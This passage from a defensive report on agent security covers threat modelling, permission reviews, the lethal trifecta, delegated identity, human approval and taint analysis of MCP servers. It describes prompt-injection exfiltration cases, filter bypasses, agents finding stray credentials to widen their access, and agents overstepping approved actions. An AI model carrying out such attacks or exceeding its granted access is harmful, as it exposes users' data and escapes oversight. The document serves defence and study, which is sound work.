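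Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed its entries in response to incidents. EchoLeak, their example of goal hijack, could also count as context poisoning, because the attack depended on a stranger's email entering Copilot's context. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excessive privilege as one cause of tool misuse, which means tool misuse overlaps with the next class on the list. These overlaps don't matter much if a team draws its own map first and then uses the list to check for omissions. The list can't replace the map, because it doesn't show where in a particular design a stranger's text meets the manager's permissions.

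### What a successful check leaves open

In many of the disclosed flaws, a check succeeded and a program then relied on something the check had not established. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) defines this pattern and presents a review procedure based on it.

Here, a trust domain is a set of components with the same security policy and assumptions. An artifact is anything that crosses from one domain to another, such as a message, a login token or a software update. A trust boundary exists from domain Dᵢ to a different domain Dⱼ if the design lets at least one artifact cross in that direction. The reverse direction is a separate boundary, since different artifacts may cross it and the receiver may need different guarantees.

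When an artifact A passes the receiver's checks, the checks establish a set of facts about it, written Φ(A). The receiver also has security requirements that must hold before it can safely process A, written Rⱼ(A). A trust boundary semantic gap exists when

Φ(A) ⊭ Rⱼ(A),

which means that the facts do not logically imply the requirements. Every check can succeed while a requirement is false.

In the email agent, A could be the model's request to send a message. The harness's checks establish Φ(A): the tool exists, the address is well formed and the agent may send mail. Rⱼ(A) includes the requirement that the manager wants this recipient to have the message. Φ(A) doesn't imply that requirement, so there is a gap even though the harness has no bug.

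Kim and colleagues call such checks "syntactic", in a broad sense that includes cryptographic signatures. A valid signature shows which key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the file is safe to run. The definition excludes missing checks and checks with bugs, so it is narrower than the definition of a trust-boundary error, which also covers properties that nobody tried to check.

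To find out what receivers typically fail to establish, Kim and colleagues reviewed 81 publicly reported security incidents from 2014 to 2025. They excluded six because the design had no relevant check or the check was broken. For the other 75, they traced the attack across each boundary and recorded what crossed, what the receiver checked and what the check did not establish. They sorted the properties that were not established into four dimensions, and one incident could involve several.

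| Dimension | What the receiver still doesn't know | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the party behind the artifact is the one it means to trust | 64 (85.3%) |
| Spatial | Whether the artifact and its effects stay within the intended places | 62 (82.7%) |
| Temporal | Whether a fact that was true at the check is still true at the time of use | 40 (53.3%) |
| Interpretation | Whether the artifact causes only the intended behaviour | 59 (78.7%) |

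These are incidents in general software, including cloud services, phones and network equipment, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail in each way. But the dimensions describe agent flaws well. DeepSeek Harness accepted a trusted address that any program could claim (identity). Claude Cowork could upload files to an attacker's account on an approved service (spatial). Anthropic's memory tool checked a file path that could lead somewhere else by the time the tool used it (temporal). In the GuardFall cases, a filter approved a command that the shell then interpreted differently from the filter (interpretation).

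The percentages are less informative than they look. The 75 incidents have 225 labels, an average of three each, so most incidents involve most of the dimensions. The sample also can't show how common semantic gaps are, because Kim and colleagues removed the incidents that didn't fit the definition. Even the definition was hard to apply, since they excluded memory-safety violations but mention memory corruption among the incidents they kept.

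### From a gap to a control

The procedure has four stages and starts after a team has chosen its ordinary controls, for example with STRIDE. In stage 1, the team finds each point where an artifact crosses from one security policy to another. It records the artifact, the receiver's checks and what those checks cover. It lists crossings without any check separately.

In stage 2, the team compares Φ(A) with Rⱼ(A) in each of the four dimensions. Design documents rarely state Rⱼ(A), so the team must infer it from the receiver's policy and from what the receiver does next. This inference is the hardest part and also the most useful, because someone has to write the assumption down.

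In stage 3, the team gives each gap a priority. A P1 gap begins at this boundary and violates the receiver's main requirement. A P2 gap makes a P1 gap worse. A P3 gap is inherited from an earlier boundary, and the team traces it back to where it began. In stage 4, the team chooses controls, starting with the P1 gaps. It might tie a credential to one session, restrict where a request can go, shorten the time between a check and its use, or verify that a program matches its source code.

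Kim and colleagues apply these ideas to the attack on SolarWinds, which makes the network-monitoring program Orion. Attackers got into the company's build environment, where source code becomes a finished program, and added a backdoor to Orion updates that SolarWinds distributed between March and June 2020. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. Kim and colleagues identify four boundaries along the attackers' route.

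| Boundary | What the checks established | Main thing left open | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world to build server | The login was valid | Whether the user was an authorised developer | P1 |
| Build server to distribution server | The program compiled and had a valid signature | Whether it did only what SolarWinds intended | P1 |
| Distribution server to customer | The signed update came unchanged from the official channel | Whether it did only what SolarWinds intended | P3 |
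| Customer to attacker's servers | The traffic followed normal internet protocols | Whether the destination was legitimate | P1 |

There were also P2 gaps, mostly about timing. For example, the backdoor stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days after it first ran, and became active long after the earlier checks.

A STRIDE analysis of the same route would identify tampering and might recommend signing the updates. SolarWinds did sign them, but the attackers had changed the program before the company signed it, so the signatures were valid and stricter signature checks would not have helped. Kim and colleagues instead recommend checking at the second boundary that the program matches its source code, for instance by rebuilding it on an independent system and comparing the results. This would also close the inherited gap at the customer's end. The fourth boundary needs its own control, such as letting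 Orion contact only SolarWinds' own servers.

The example shows why the placement of a control matters, but it is weak evidence that the procedure would have found the problem in time. SolarWinds has not published its build system's design, so Kim and colleagues reconstructed it from reports written after the attack. One of their five trust domains is the attacker's own infrastructure, which a designer in 2019 could have drawn only as the internet in general. Fischhoff's experiments showed the danger of this kind of hindsight. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test is retrospective, that they have not tried the procedure on a system under development, and that different architects may find different gaps.

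### How many threats do analysts find?

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people apply STRIDE. In the main part of their study, 41 master's students in computer science, working in ten teams, analysed all or part of an online newspaper system from about 50 pages of documentation. Each team had lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish. Two security experts decided which threats applied and marked the reports.

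On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 incorrect ones. Across all ten teams, about 81% of the reported threats were correct, but the teams found only about 35% of the threats they should have found, so omissions were a much bigger problem than false alarms. Excluding the time spent writing up results, teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, the share of threats found falls to about 29%. Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more threats, so scheduling a longer session may not help.

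Professionals might do better than these students, although the students had more training in threat modelling than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. The experts took their list of threats from STRIDE's own catalogue, and a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry there. The study therefore measures how completely the teams applied STRIDE, but it can't show how many of the flaws that attackers would later exploit are in the catalogue.

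*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared two ways of applying STRIDE by having 45 students analyse a home-monitoring system. Some examined each element of the diagram separately, and the others examined each interaction between elements. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of their threats were correct or how quickly they found them, but the results also did not show that the two variants perform equally well. The original 2018 experiment did find a difference in the share of existing threats that participants found.

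Participants in both studies reported relatively few elevation-of-privilege threats. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, this is partly because the catalogue has more entries for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Elevation of privilege still matters for agents because it includes confused deputy problems, so a team reviewing an agent might start with that category.

The best comparison of methods for agents comes from Aviv and colleagues' work on the Agent Payments Protocol. They used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which has a language model carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of the five architectures. The resulting 124 threat descriptions covered 19 of the 48 threats fully and 13 partly, missed the other 16, and added nothing that the catalogue lacked.

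The STRIDE runs missed only one of nine threats involving false or misused authority, but four of seven involving accountability, such as a marketplace that hides which seller set the terms. They also missed four of ten in which someone manipulates the meaning of a transaction. For example, a misleading product description can lead an agent to prepare a payment the user never intended, and the signature on that payment will still be valid. This is a semantic gap in Kim and colleagues' sense, so STRIDE is plausibly weak against such threats.

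But the comparison's design favours MAESTRO in several ways. Aviv and colleagues wrote the catalogue themselves, so its 48 threats are not an independent or complete list. They ran STRIDE only once on each architecture, and another run might have found more threats. A language model judged which threats matched, and the researchers checked by hand only the matches it proposed, so it may have overlooked some. However, two outside annotators eventually agreed that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct. The tool also received the same descriptions of the protocol's stages and security properties that underlie the catalogue, which may have made its results agree more with the catalogue.

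People seem to agree more readily on how serious a known threat is. In the same study, eight raters scored threats from the catalogue, and their scores produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This agreement can make a threat model look more reliable than it is, because severity scores don't account for threats that nobody listed.

One study suggests that a language model can't yet do the whole job. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) gave eight models descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the best one scored 68.75% on a measure that penalises missed categories, wrong categories and unusable answers. That model found 11 of the 14 correct categories but also chose seven wrong ones. Models with extra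 training on security or telecommunications were not consistently better.

Those were small open models with one to eight billion parameters, far less capable than the best current ones, and the test covered only six threats. Sorting a threat into categories is also a different task from finding it. The result is a good reason not to rely on a small local model for threat modelling, but it doesn't show how well a leading model would do. Aviv and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5.3, and its runs still missed a third of their catalogue. A team can reasonably use a model to suggest threats that its analysts have overlooked, as long as nobody treats the combined list as complete.

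## How can a team check whether an agent's tools have too much permission?

In a permission review, a team assumes that someone will mislead the agent and works out how much harm it could then do. This depends less on foresight than threat modelling, in which the team tries to predict how someone might mislead the agent. If an agent has no way to delete mail, even an attack the team didn't predict can't make it do so. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a prompt injection that achieves little in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions but could steal data from one with broad file access and stored credentials.

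Excess permission was not rare in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues relabelled by hand. Once someone has listed an unneeded permission, removing it is usually easy. Noticing which permissions become dangerous in combination is harder, and teams can be tempted to keep a broad permission and rely on an approval prompt to make it safe.

### Listing what each tool can do

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what it can modify and whether it can communicate outside the system. The Forum also recommends least privilege and having a person confirm irreversible steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, discusses whose credentials the agent uses.

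Suppose the purchasing manager's email agent came with six tools. Five use the manager's login, and the sixth is for notes, which the harness saves. A review for the task of answering a supplier's question might look like this.

| Tool | Can read | Can change or send | Can anyone undo it? | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | The whole mailbox | Nothing | Nothing to undo | Yes, but only one thread |
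| Search contracts | Every contract the manager can open | Nothing | Nothing to undo | Yes, but only this supplier's |
| Save draft | Nothing | Adds a draft | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | Nothing | Sends any text to any address | No | Only once the manager has seen the draft |
| Delete mail | Nothing | Removes messages | Until the mail system purges them | No |
| Save note | Earlier notes | Adds text to later sessions | Yes, if someone notices | Probably not |

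Only one row ends in a plain no. More often, the task needs the tool but not its full range. For instance, the agent has to search mail, but the search covers everything the manager has ever received, and the supplier asked about one delivery. The "undo" column also makes the search tools look safer than they are. They change nothing, but if the agent later uses another tool to send out a contract it found, nobody can get the contract back.

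The table describes the tools the developer meant the agent to have, but the credentials behind them may allow more. An API key, a fixed secret that lets a program use a service, typically gives broad access to that whole service, according to NIST. Removing "delete mail" from the model's list of tools does not change what the key permits. This doesn't matter while the listed tools are the agent's only route to the mail server, but an agent that can also run shell commands may be able to find the key and use it directly.

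People often leave keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A reviewer therefore has to list the credentials the agent can reach as well as its tools. If a coding agent runs on a programmer's laptop under the programmer's account, the reviewer should record that its shell can do everything the programmer can do, unless a sandbox prevents it.

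The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to narrow access. Users of some products can allow or block a tool for one task, or grant access to sensitive information only once. Some agents can browse the web in a "logged out" mode, without the user's credentials. A team can test an unfamiliar tool in a sandbox before connecting it to real data. The Forum adds that these controls depend on how carefully developers implement them, and that a protocol such as MCP does not guarantee them.

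Another approach, "adaptive least privilege", grants each permission only when a task requires it and revokes it immediately afterwards. This would work well for the supplier's question but works poorly for recurring tasks, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Someone must either renew the permission each morning, which removes much of the benefit, or let the agent keep it.

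### Permissions that are dangerous together

A tool can pass this review and still be unsafe beside another. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a name to the combination behind EchoLeak and similar attacks. The trifecta consists of

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model, and
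- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

The trifecta is a property of the whole agent, because its parts can come from different tools. In the Snyk Labs attack, a reviewer who checked only the server that fetched web pages would have found no private data in it, and one who checked only the file converter would have found no way to send data to the internet. Connecting a new tool is therefore a reason to recheck the existing ones.

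Meta published a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. Under this rule, until researchers can make models reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

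Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes an agent makes as well as messages it sends. For example, an email agent might be able to read strangers' messages and delete mail, but not send anything. It lacks one part of the trifecta because it can't pass the manager's data to anyone. It still breaks the Rule of Two, which is the right result because a stranger's email could make it empty the mailbox.

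Even so, two properties can be enough for serious harm. An agent that reads bug reports from the public and can close or delete them has no private data, yet a hostile report might cause it to delete the others. A team could avoid this by counting the bug tracker as a sensitive system, but then the rule's protection depends on how broadly people define "sensitive". An agent with private data and a way to send it can also email it to the wrong person, even without hostile input.

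The rule applies only within one session, so a team might try to comply by letting the agent read strangers' emails in one session and send messages in another. That works only if nothing the strangers wrote reaches the session that sends messages. The email agent's saved notes would carry the strangers' text into that session.

The most common complaint is that the trifecta restricts too many uses. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how many. Bowley's examples include invoices and customer records as private data, and customers' emails and suppliers' documents as untrusted input. Much office work consists of comparing such private data with such untrusted input and then writing to somebody.

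The Frontier Model Forum accepts that restricting an agent's scope can make it less usable, and asks deployers to weigh restrictions against usability. It considers a ban on combining all three properties most useful for higher-risk cases. For an email agent, it suggests three partial limits: processing mail only from trusted senders, giving the agent access to less of the inbox, or letting it send mail only to approved recipients.

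For the purchasing manager, limiting recipients is probably the best of these options. A trusted supplier can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account, so a familiar sender doesn't make an email safe. Letting the agent read fewer emails reduces what an attacker could steal, but the agent could still send those emails to the attacker. A fixed list of recipients blocks that obvious way to steal data and would rarely inconvenience the manager, since most replies go to people already in the conversation.

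Teams also need to close less obvious routes for leaking data. An agent can leak private data by opening a web address that contains it, which a reviewer who looks only for a tool named "send" would miss. Some developers now stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Nearly every tool in the manager's agent acts under the manager's identity. NIST sees this as an old mistake, now repeated with agents. People give an agent their own password or token because it is convenient, and afterwards nobody can show whether the person or the agent took an action. This matters particularly for payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction. DeepSeek Harness had the same problem when it logged an agent's permission change as the user's.

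The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and to delegate part of that operator's authority to the agent. The OAuth standard already supports this. For the supplier's question, the mail service might issue a token that lets the manager's agent read one thread and save one draft during the next ten minutes. If the supplier's email then contained an instruction to look for payroll figures, the service would deny access to them regardless of the model's output. Both the agent and the manager would appear in the log.

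The ten-minute limit matters because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Someone who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. NIST notes that developers commonly run short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the credentials should be equally short-lived. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard adds protection by tying a token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

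Delegating permission becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Each handover should narrow the permission, or at least not widen it. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a program ask for a precise permission instead of a broad preset one. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is being developed to carry the original limits along a chain of people and agents.

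These standards do not yet form a complete system. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents and how an enterprise might identify them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that existing identity frameworks assume predictable software that acts for a single authenticated party. NIST's authors agree that the standards must evolve but argue that they are good enough to build on now, at least inside companies. An online shop has less control because it doesn't manage its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer. NIST's series continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which moves from common mistakes to the design of identity systems.

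A reader commenting under the first NIST post raises what is probably the main objection, that an agent may switch tools, delegate or find another path to its goal after a service authorises it. Even if every identity is known and every permission is valid, nobody may be able to tell whether the agent is still doing what its user intended. With the ten-minute token, the email agent could still copy confidential prices into its one permitted draft in response to a request in the supplier's email. Someone would have to read the draft to catch this.

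### How cautious the published guidance is

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance comes from six national agencies and is published by both the Australian Signals Directorate and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. It also asks organisations to consider other solutions before using an agent, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

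The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief is more permissive. It recognises that users who are more skilled and tolerant of risk may be better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, the outside services an agent interacts with, and users, who decide how much access to grant.

The agencies and the Forum recommend similar controls, including least privilege and established security practice. The agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, and the Forum wants confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible ones. They disagree about whether good controls justify giving an agent sensitive work. This is unsurprising, since the agencies are responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and the Forum represents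 companies that develop AI.

Read literally, the agencies' advice would rule out the manager's agent, because supplier contracts are sensitive. Many companies will find that too strict. The Forum's approach leaves the decision to deployers, but the NIST publication describes early deployments as putting features and immediate value ahead of security. A team could reasonably take the agencies' rule as its default and ask for a written reason for each exception.

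### Is human approval a dependable control?

Meta's rule, the agencies and the Forum all rely on a person to check the most dangerous actions, which helps only if that person notices when something is wrong.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 people recruited online, most of them well educated and 39% of them IT or technical workers. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an AI agent's help. The tasks were

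- writing a cover letter,
- choosing a job candidate,
- preparing a medical report,
- assessing a candidate's code,
- researching a question on the web,
- choosing a software library,
- booking appointments and travel,
- answering email, and
- choosing transport for a trip.

The researchers set up every task so that the agent would work against its user. In the email task, for example, the agent sent private information to an attacker and deleted the evidence.

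Participants did not know that the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

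Among those who saw only the initial notice, 2.7% correctly described the attack. The matching figure for the interrupting alert appears to be 17.2%.

The most discouraging result is that users reported something odd only 25% of the time, even though the alert appeared when something was really wrong and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. A real product's alerts would be less accurate, missing some attacks and interrupting harmless work.

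Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of completed tasks, because they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. They describe three randomly assigned groups of about 100, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. This discrepancy weakens the comparison between warnings. It affects the main finding less, because detection was poor in all three groups.

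Detection also varied with how easily people could check the agent's work. With the interrupting alert, detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web research task and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 7.9% to 15% in the transport task. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% is about three people. The pattern is still plausible, because anyone can reread a cover letter, while checking an email may mean searching through other messages.

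Knowing about a danger did little to help participants detect attacks. They rated the medical task the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but detected only 7.3% of its attacks. Technical specialists did slightly worse than other users under the initial notice (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the gap is small for such a strong claim.

Users who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as evidence of a careful system. Li and colleagues cite the alert group's high pleasantness ratings as evidence that users welcome useful interruptions. But the highest average rating, 4.59, came from people in that group who had noticed nothing, while those who had noticed an attack gave an average of 3.96.

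The experiment tested warnings, not approval prompts, and a prompt that names a specific action might work better. It also lasted only about 40 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of clicking "allow". Evidence on that kind of fatigue is more indirect. Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention as requests accumulated. NIST points to a known attack on login systems, in which someone floods a user with login requests until the user approves one, and expects agents that ask too often to create the same reflex. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", and lists the effect of fatigue among the questions that still need study.

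One response is to take the person out of most decisions. Willison reports that Anthropic has made auto mode, which approves Claude Code's actions automatically, the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans, even though it still lets through roughly one in six of the actions in which Claude goes too far.

A team can also have the agent ask for approval less often. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which routine steps could run automatically and people would decide only on consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions. For example, a manager's agent might answer a supplier by searching the mail, searching the contracts, saving a draft and sending it. If the agent asks only before sending, the manager sees one prompt instead of four and has more reason to read it.

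This helps reduce fatigue, but it does not make actions easier to check. Participants found actions like sending an email hard to judge even when an alert stopped them. A prompt with only a request for permission to send mail gives the manager nothing to judge. A more helpful prompt would show that the message has a contract attached, that the manager has never written to this address, and that the address came from the supplier's email. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that warnings show where information came from and make checking easy.

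Users can also approve actions in advance. A NIST publication mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions together instead of answering a prompt for each one. The plan is most useful if the agent makes it before reading any untrusted content and the harness then blocks actions outside it.

Frequent questions are also risky because people get used to answering them. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then act as the user. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to request sensitive information this way, but a tired user may still enter a password when asked.

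These prompts fail if the attacker can click the button, as in Claude Dispatch, or if the user clicks it without reading. A limit in the sending tool avoids both problems. If the manager's agent can reply only to people already in the thread, it cannot email a contract to a new address, even if the manager approves the message without reading it.

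## How can a team trace what untrusted input is able to influence?

A permission review shows what the purchasing manager's email agent could do if someone misled it, but not which of those actions a supplier's email can influence, or by what route. Programmers have long had a method for tracing this in ordinary software, and researchers adapted it to agents in 2025 and 2026. The method works on the code around the model but can't follow text through the model itself. Several newer designs therefore restrict what untrusted text can influence. They stop nearly all the attacks in published tests, but agents that use them complete fewer tasks.

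### Following input through a program

Source-to-sink analysis, also called taint analysis, traces untrusted input through a program's code. An analyst lists the sources, where such input enters, and the sinks, which are operations that do harm if the input controls them. An analysis program then marks every value from a source and everything the code computes from those values. It raises an alert if a marked value can reach a sink without passing an adequate check, called a sanitiser.

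*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to MCP servers. The sources are the arguments a model fills in when it calls a tool, and there are three kinds of sink, each with its own sanitiser.

| Sink | What can go wrong | Check that clears the path |
|---|---|---|
| Running a shell command | The argument adds a command of its own | Neutralising characters that the shell treats as special |
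| Sending a web request | The server contacts a machine on a private network | Validating the address |
| Opening a file | The path leads outside the permitted folder | Working out the file's real location first |

Suppose the email agent's contract search accepts a file name. The analysis starts at that argument, follows it through the tool's code, and raises an alert if the tool opens the file without first resolving the name to its actual location.

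The analysis is only as reliable as its lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) points out that analysers search between sources and sinks declared in advance, while real projects often have undocumented ones. If nobody lists the agent's saved notes as a source, the analysis will treat a supplier's sentence in those notes as harmless. The list of sanitisers can also be wrong. In the GuardFall cases, there was a filter between the model and the shell, so an analyser that accepted it as adequate would have raised no alert.

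### Where the trail breaks

An analyser can trace a value through ordinary code line by line. With a model, any part of the context may affect any word of the output. If the model puts an address in a tool call, nothing in the code shows whether the address came from the manager or the supplier.

Most tools that analyse code treat everything the model writes as untrusted. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes models as a possible new source of untrusted input for sinks that programmers already know. The analyser TaintP2X traces values written by a model towards sensitive operations, and Sun and colleagues treat tool arguments as sources, which has the same effect. This approach is simple and errs on the safe side, but it can't distinguish a call the manager wanted from one a stranger caused, because a model wrote the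 arguments of both.

Software that watches the agent as it runs has more to go on, because it knows what the model has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to all the data an agent handles. When a model reads items x₁ to xₙ, its output gets the label

ℓ(output) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ),

where ⊔ combines labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a single untrusted item makes the output untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of people allowed to read the item, and the output keeps only the people who appear on every list.

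Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the second kind of label. Alex asks an agent to handle some unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes can be read only by people allowed to read both emails: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent can't send its answer to Marco without asking Alex. The example involves no attacker, which shows that the labels also protect against a model's unintentional mistakes.

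If the original data is labeled correctly, this rule never misses a direct influence, but it overstates most of them. After the agent reads one stranger's email, nothing it writes for the rest of the session counts as trusted. Security researchers call this problem label creep. Costa and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to find a smaller set of messages that supports a comparable answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, but they left it out of their own system to keep the system simple. As of November 2026, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes precise tracking through a model's output as a challenge.

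### What the analysers have found

In the largest of these scans, Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far. The program analyses the code for suspicious paths and works out which tool each path belongs to. It then runs the server with monitors on the sinks, gives an agent requests that should lead to the suspect tool, and revises the requests according to how far they get. It reports a flaw only after an agent has triggered it.

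In a comparison with two earlier tools, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms, while the others had false-alarm rates of 24.6% and 43.1%. It missed 7.7% of the flaws, while the others missed between 63.8% and 73.1%. VIPER-MCP avoided false alarms largely because it discards whatever it can't exploit. The miss rate is more informative, but researchers can measure it only against flaws they already know about, so it may not hold for the full scan.

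Repositories with none of the 106 flaws may still be unsafe, because the scan covered only three types of flaw in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It left out authentication and deployment settings, and any tool meant to run commands. The scan therefore wouldn't count a shell tool that any stranger's email can reach as a vulnerability, though it should worry anyone who reviews the agent's permissions.

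Kumar and colleagues' scan flagged a far larger share of MCP servers, but it counted many kinds of warnings, whereas VIPER-MCP counts three kinds of exploits. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) distinguishes warnings from exploits in its reports. Its analyser, SCAN-MCP, produces "candidates", which count as confirmed only after an analyst has reproduced them in a sandbox. SCAN-MCP also looks for dangerous chains that run through several tools, which an analysis of one tool at a time can't find.

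A scan that finds no vulnerabilities may only mean that the scanner couldn't parse the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested one scanner on a small sample of nine vulnerable servers. Its code analysis detected both servers written in Python but missed all seven in JavaScript, which it could not parse properly. When the scanner ran the same servers in a sandbox and monitored their behaviour, it detected all nine.

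MCP projects are also hard for general-purpose analysers to trace. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examined 200 of them by hand and found that developers register their tools in many different ways, so an analyser may not recognise where outside input enters. Hostile text can also travel from a web page through a tool's result and into the model, and an analyser that follows only the arguments going into a tool will not detect it.

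Other analysers examine the agent application instead of the server. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents one that follows data through Python code and checks for exposed credentials, risky MCP settings and excessive privileges. Its test set has 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. The analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) scanned 67 agent projects, with 37,542 source files, in 50.8 minutes, which is fast enough for a team to run it on every release.

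Each analyser checks only for particular properties. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reviews several and finds that none checks whether an agent can repeat a costly action without limit. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), which audits agent software, acknowledges that some facts are not in the code. For the email agent, these might include what its API key permits and who can upload files to the contract archive. The team has to get such facts from its own map of the system.

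### Patterns that limit influence by design

A team can design an agent to limit what untrusted text can influence, rather than rely on an analyser to find missing checks after the code is written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". The paper describes six patterns that come close to this in different ways.

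| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Mislead the choice, if the text is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content that those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a false answer about its own document |
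| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

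In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. If the assistant plans before reading the calendar, it commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the schedule that John receives.

These patterns work because they prevent the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this restriction is unavoidable for now, since they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

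### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains it with a small task in which an agent finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The program will read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
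2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

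A hostile message in the channel might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but it can't add a step to the program. Whether the meeting time reaches the attacker then depends on the policy. Requiring recipients to come from a trusted source would block the attack, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

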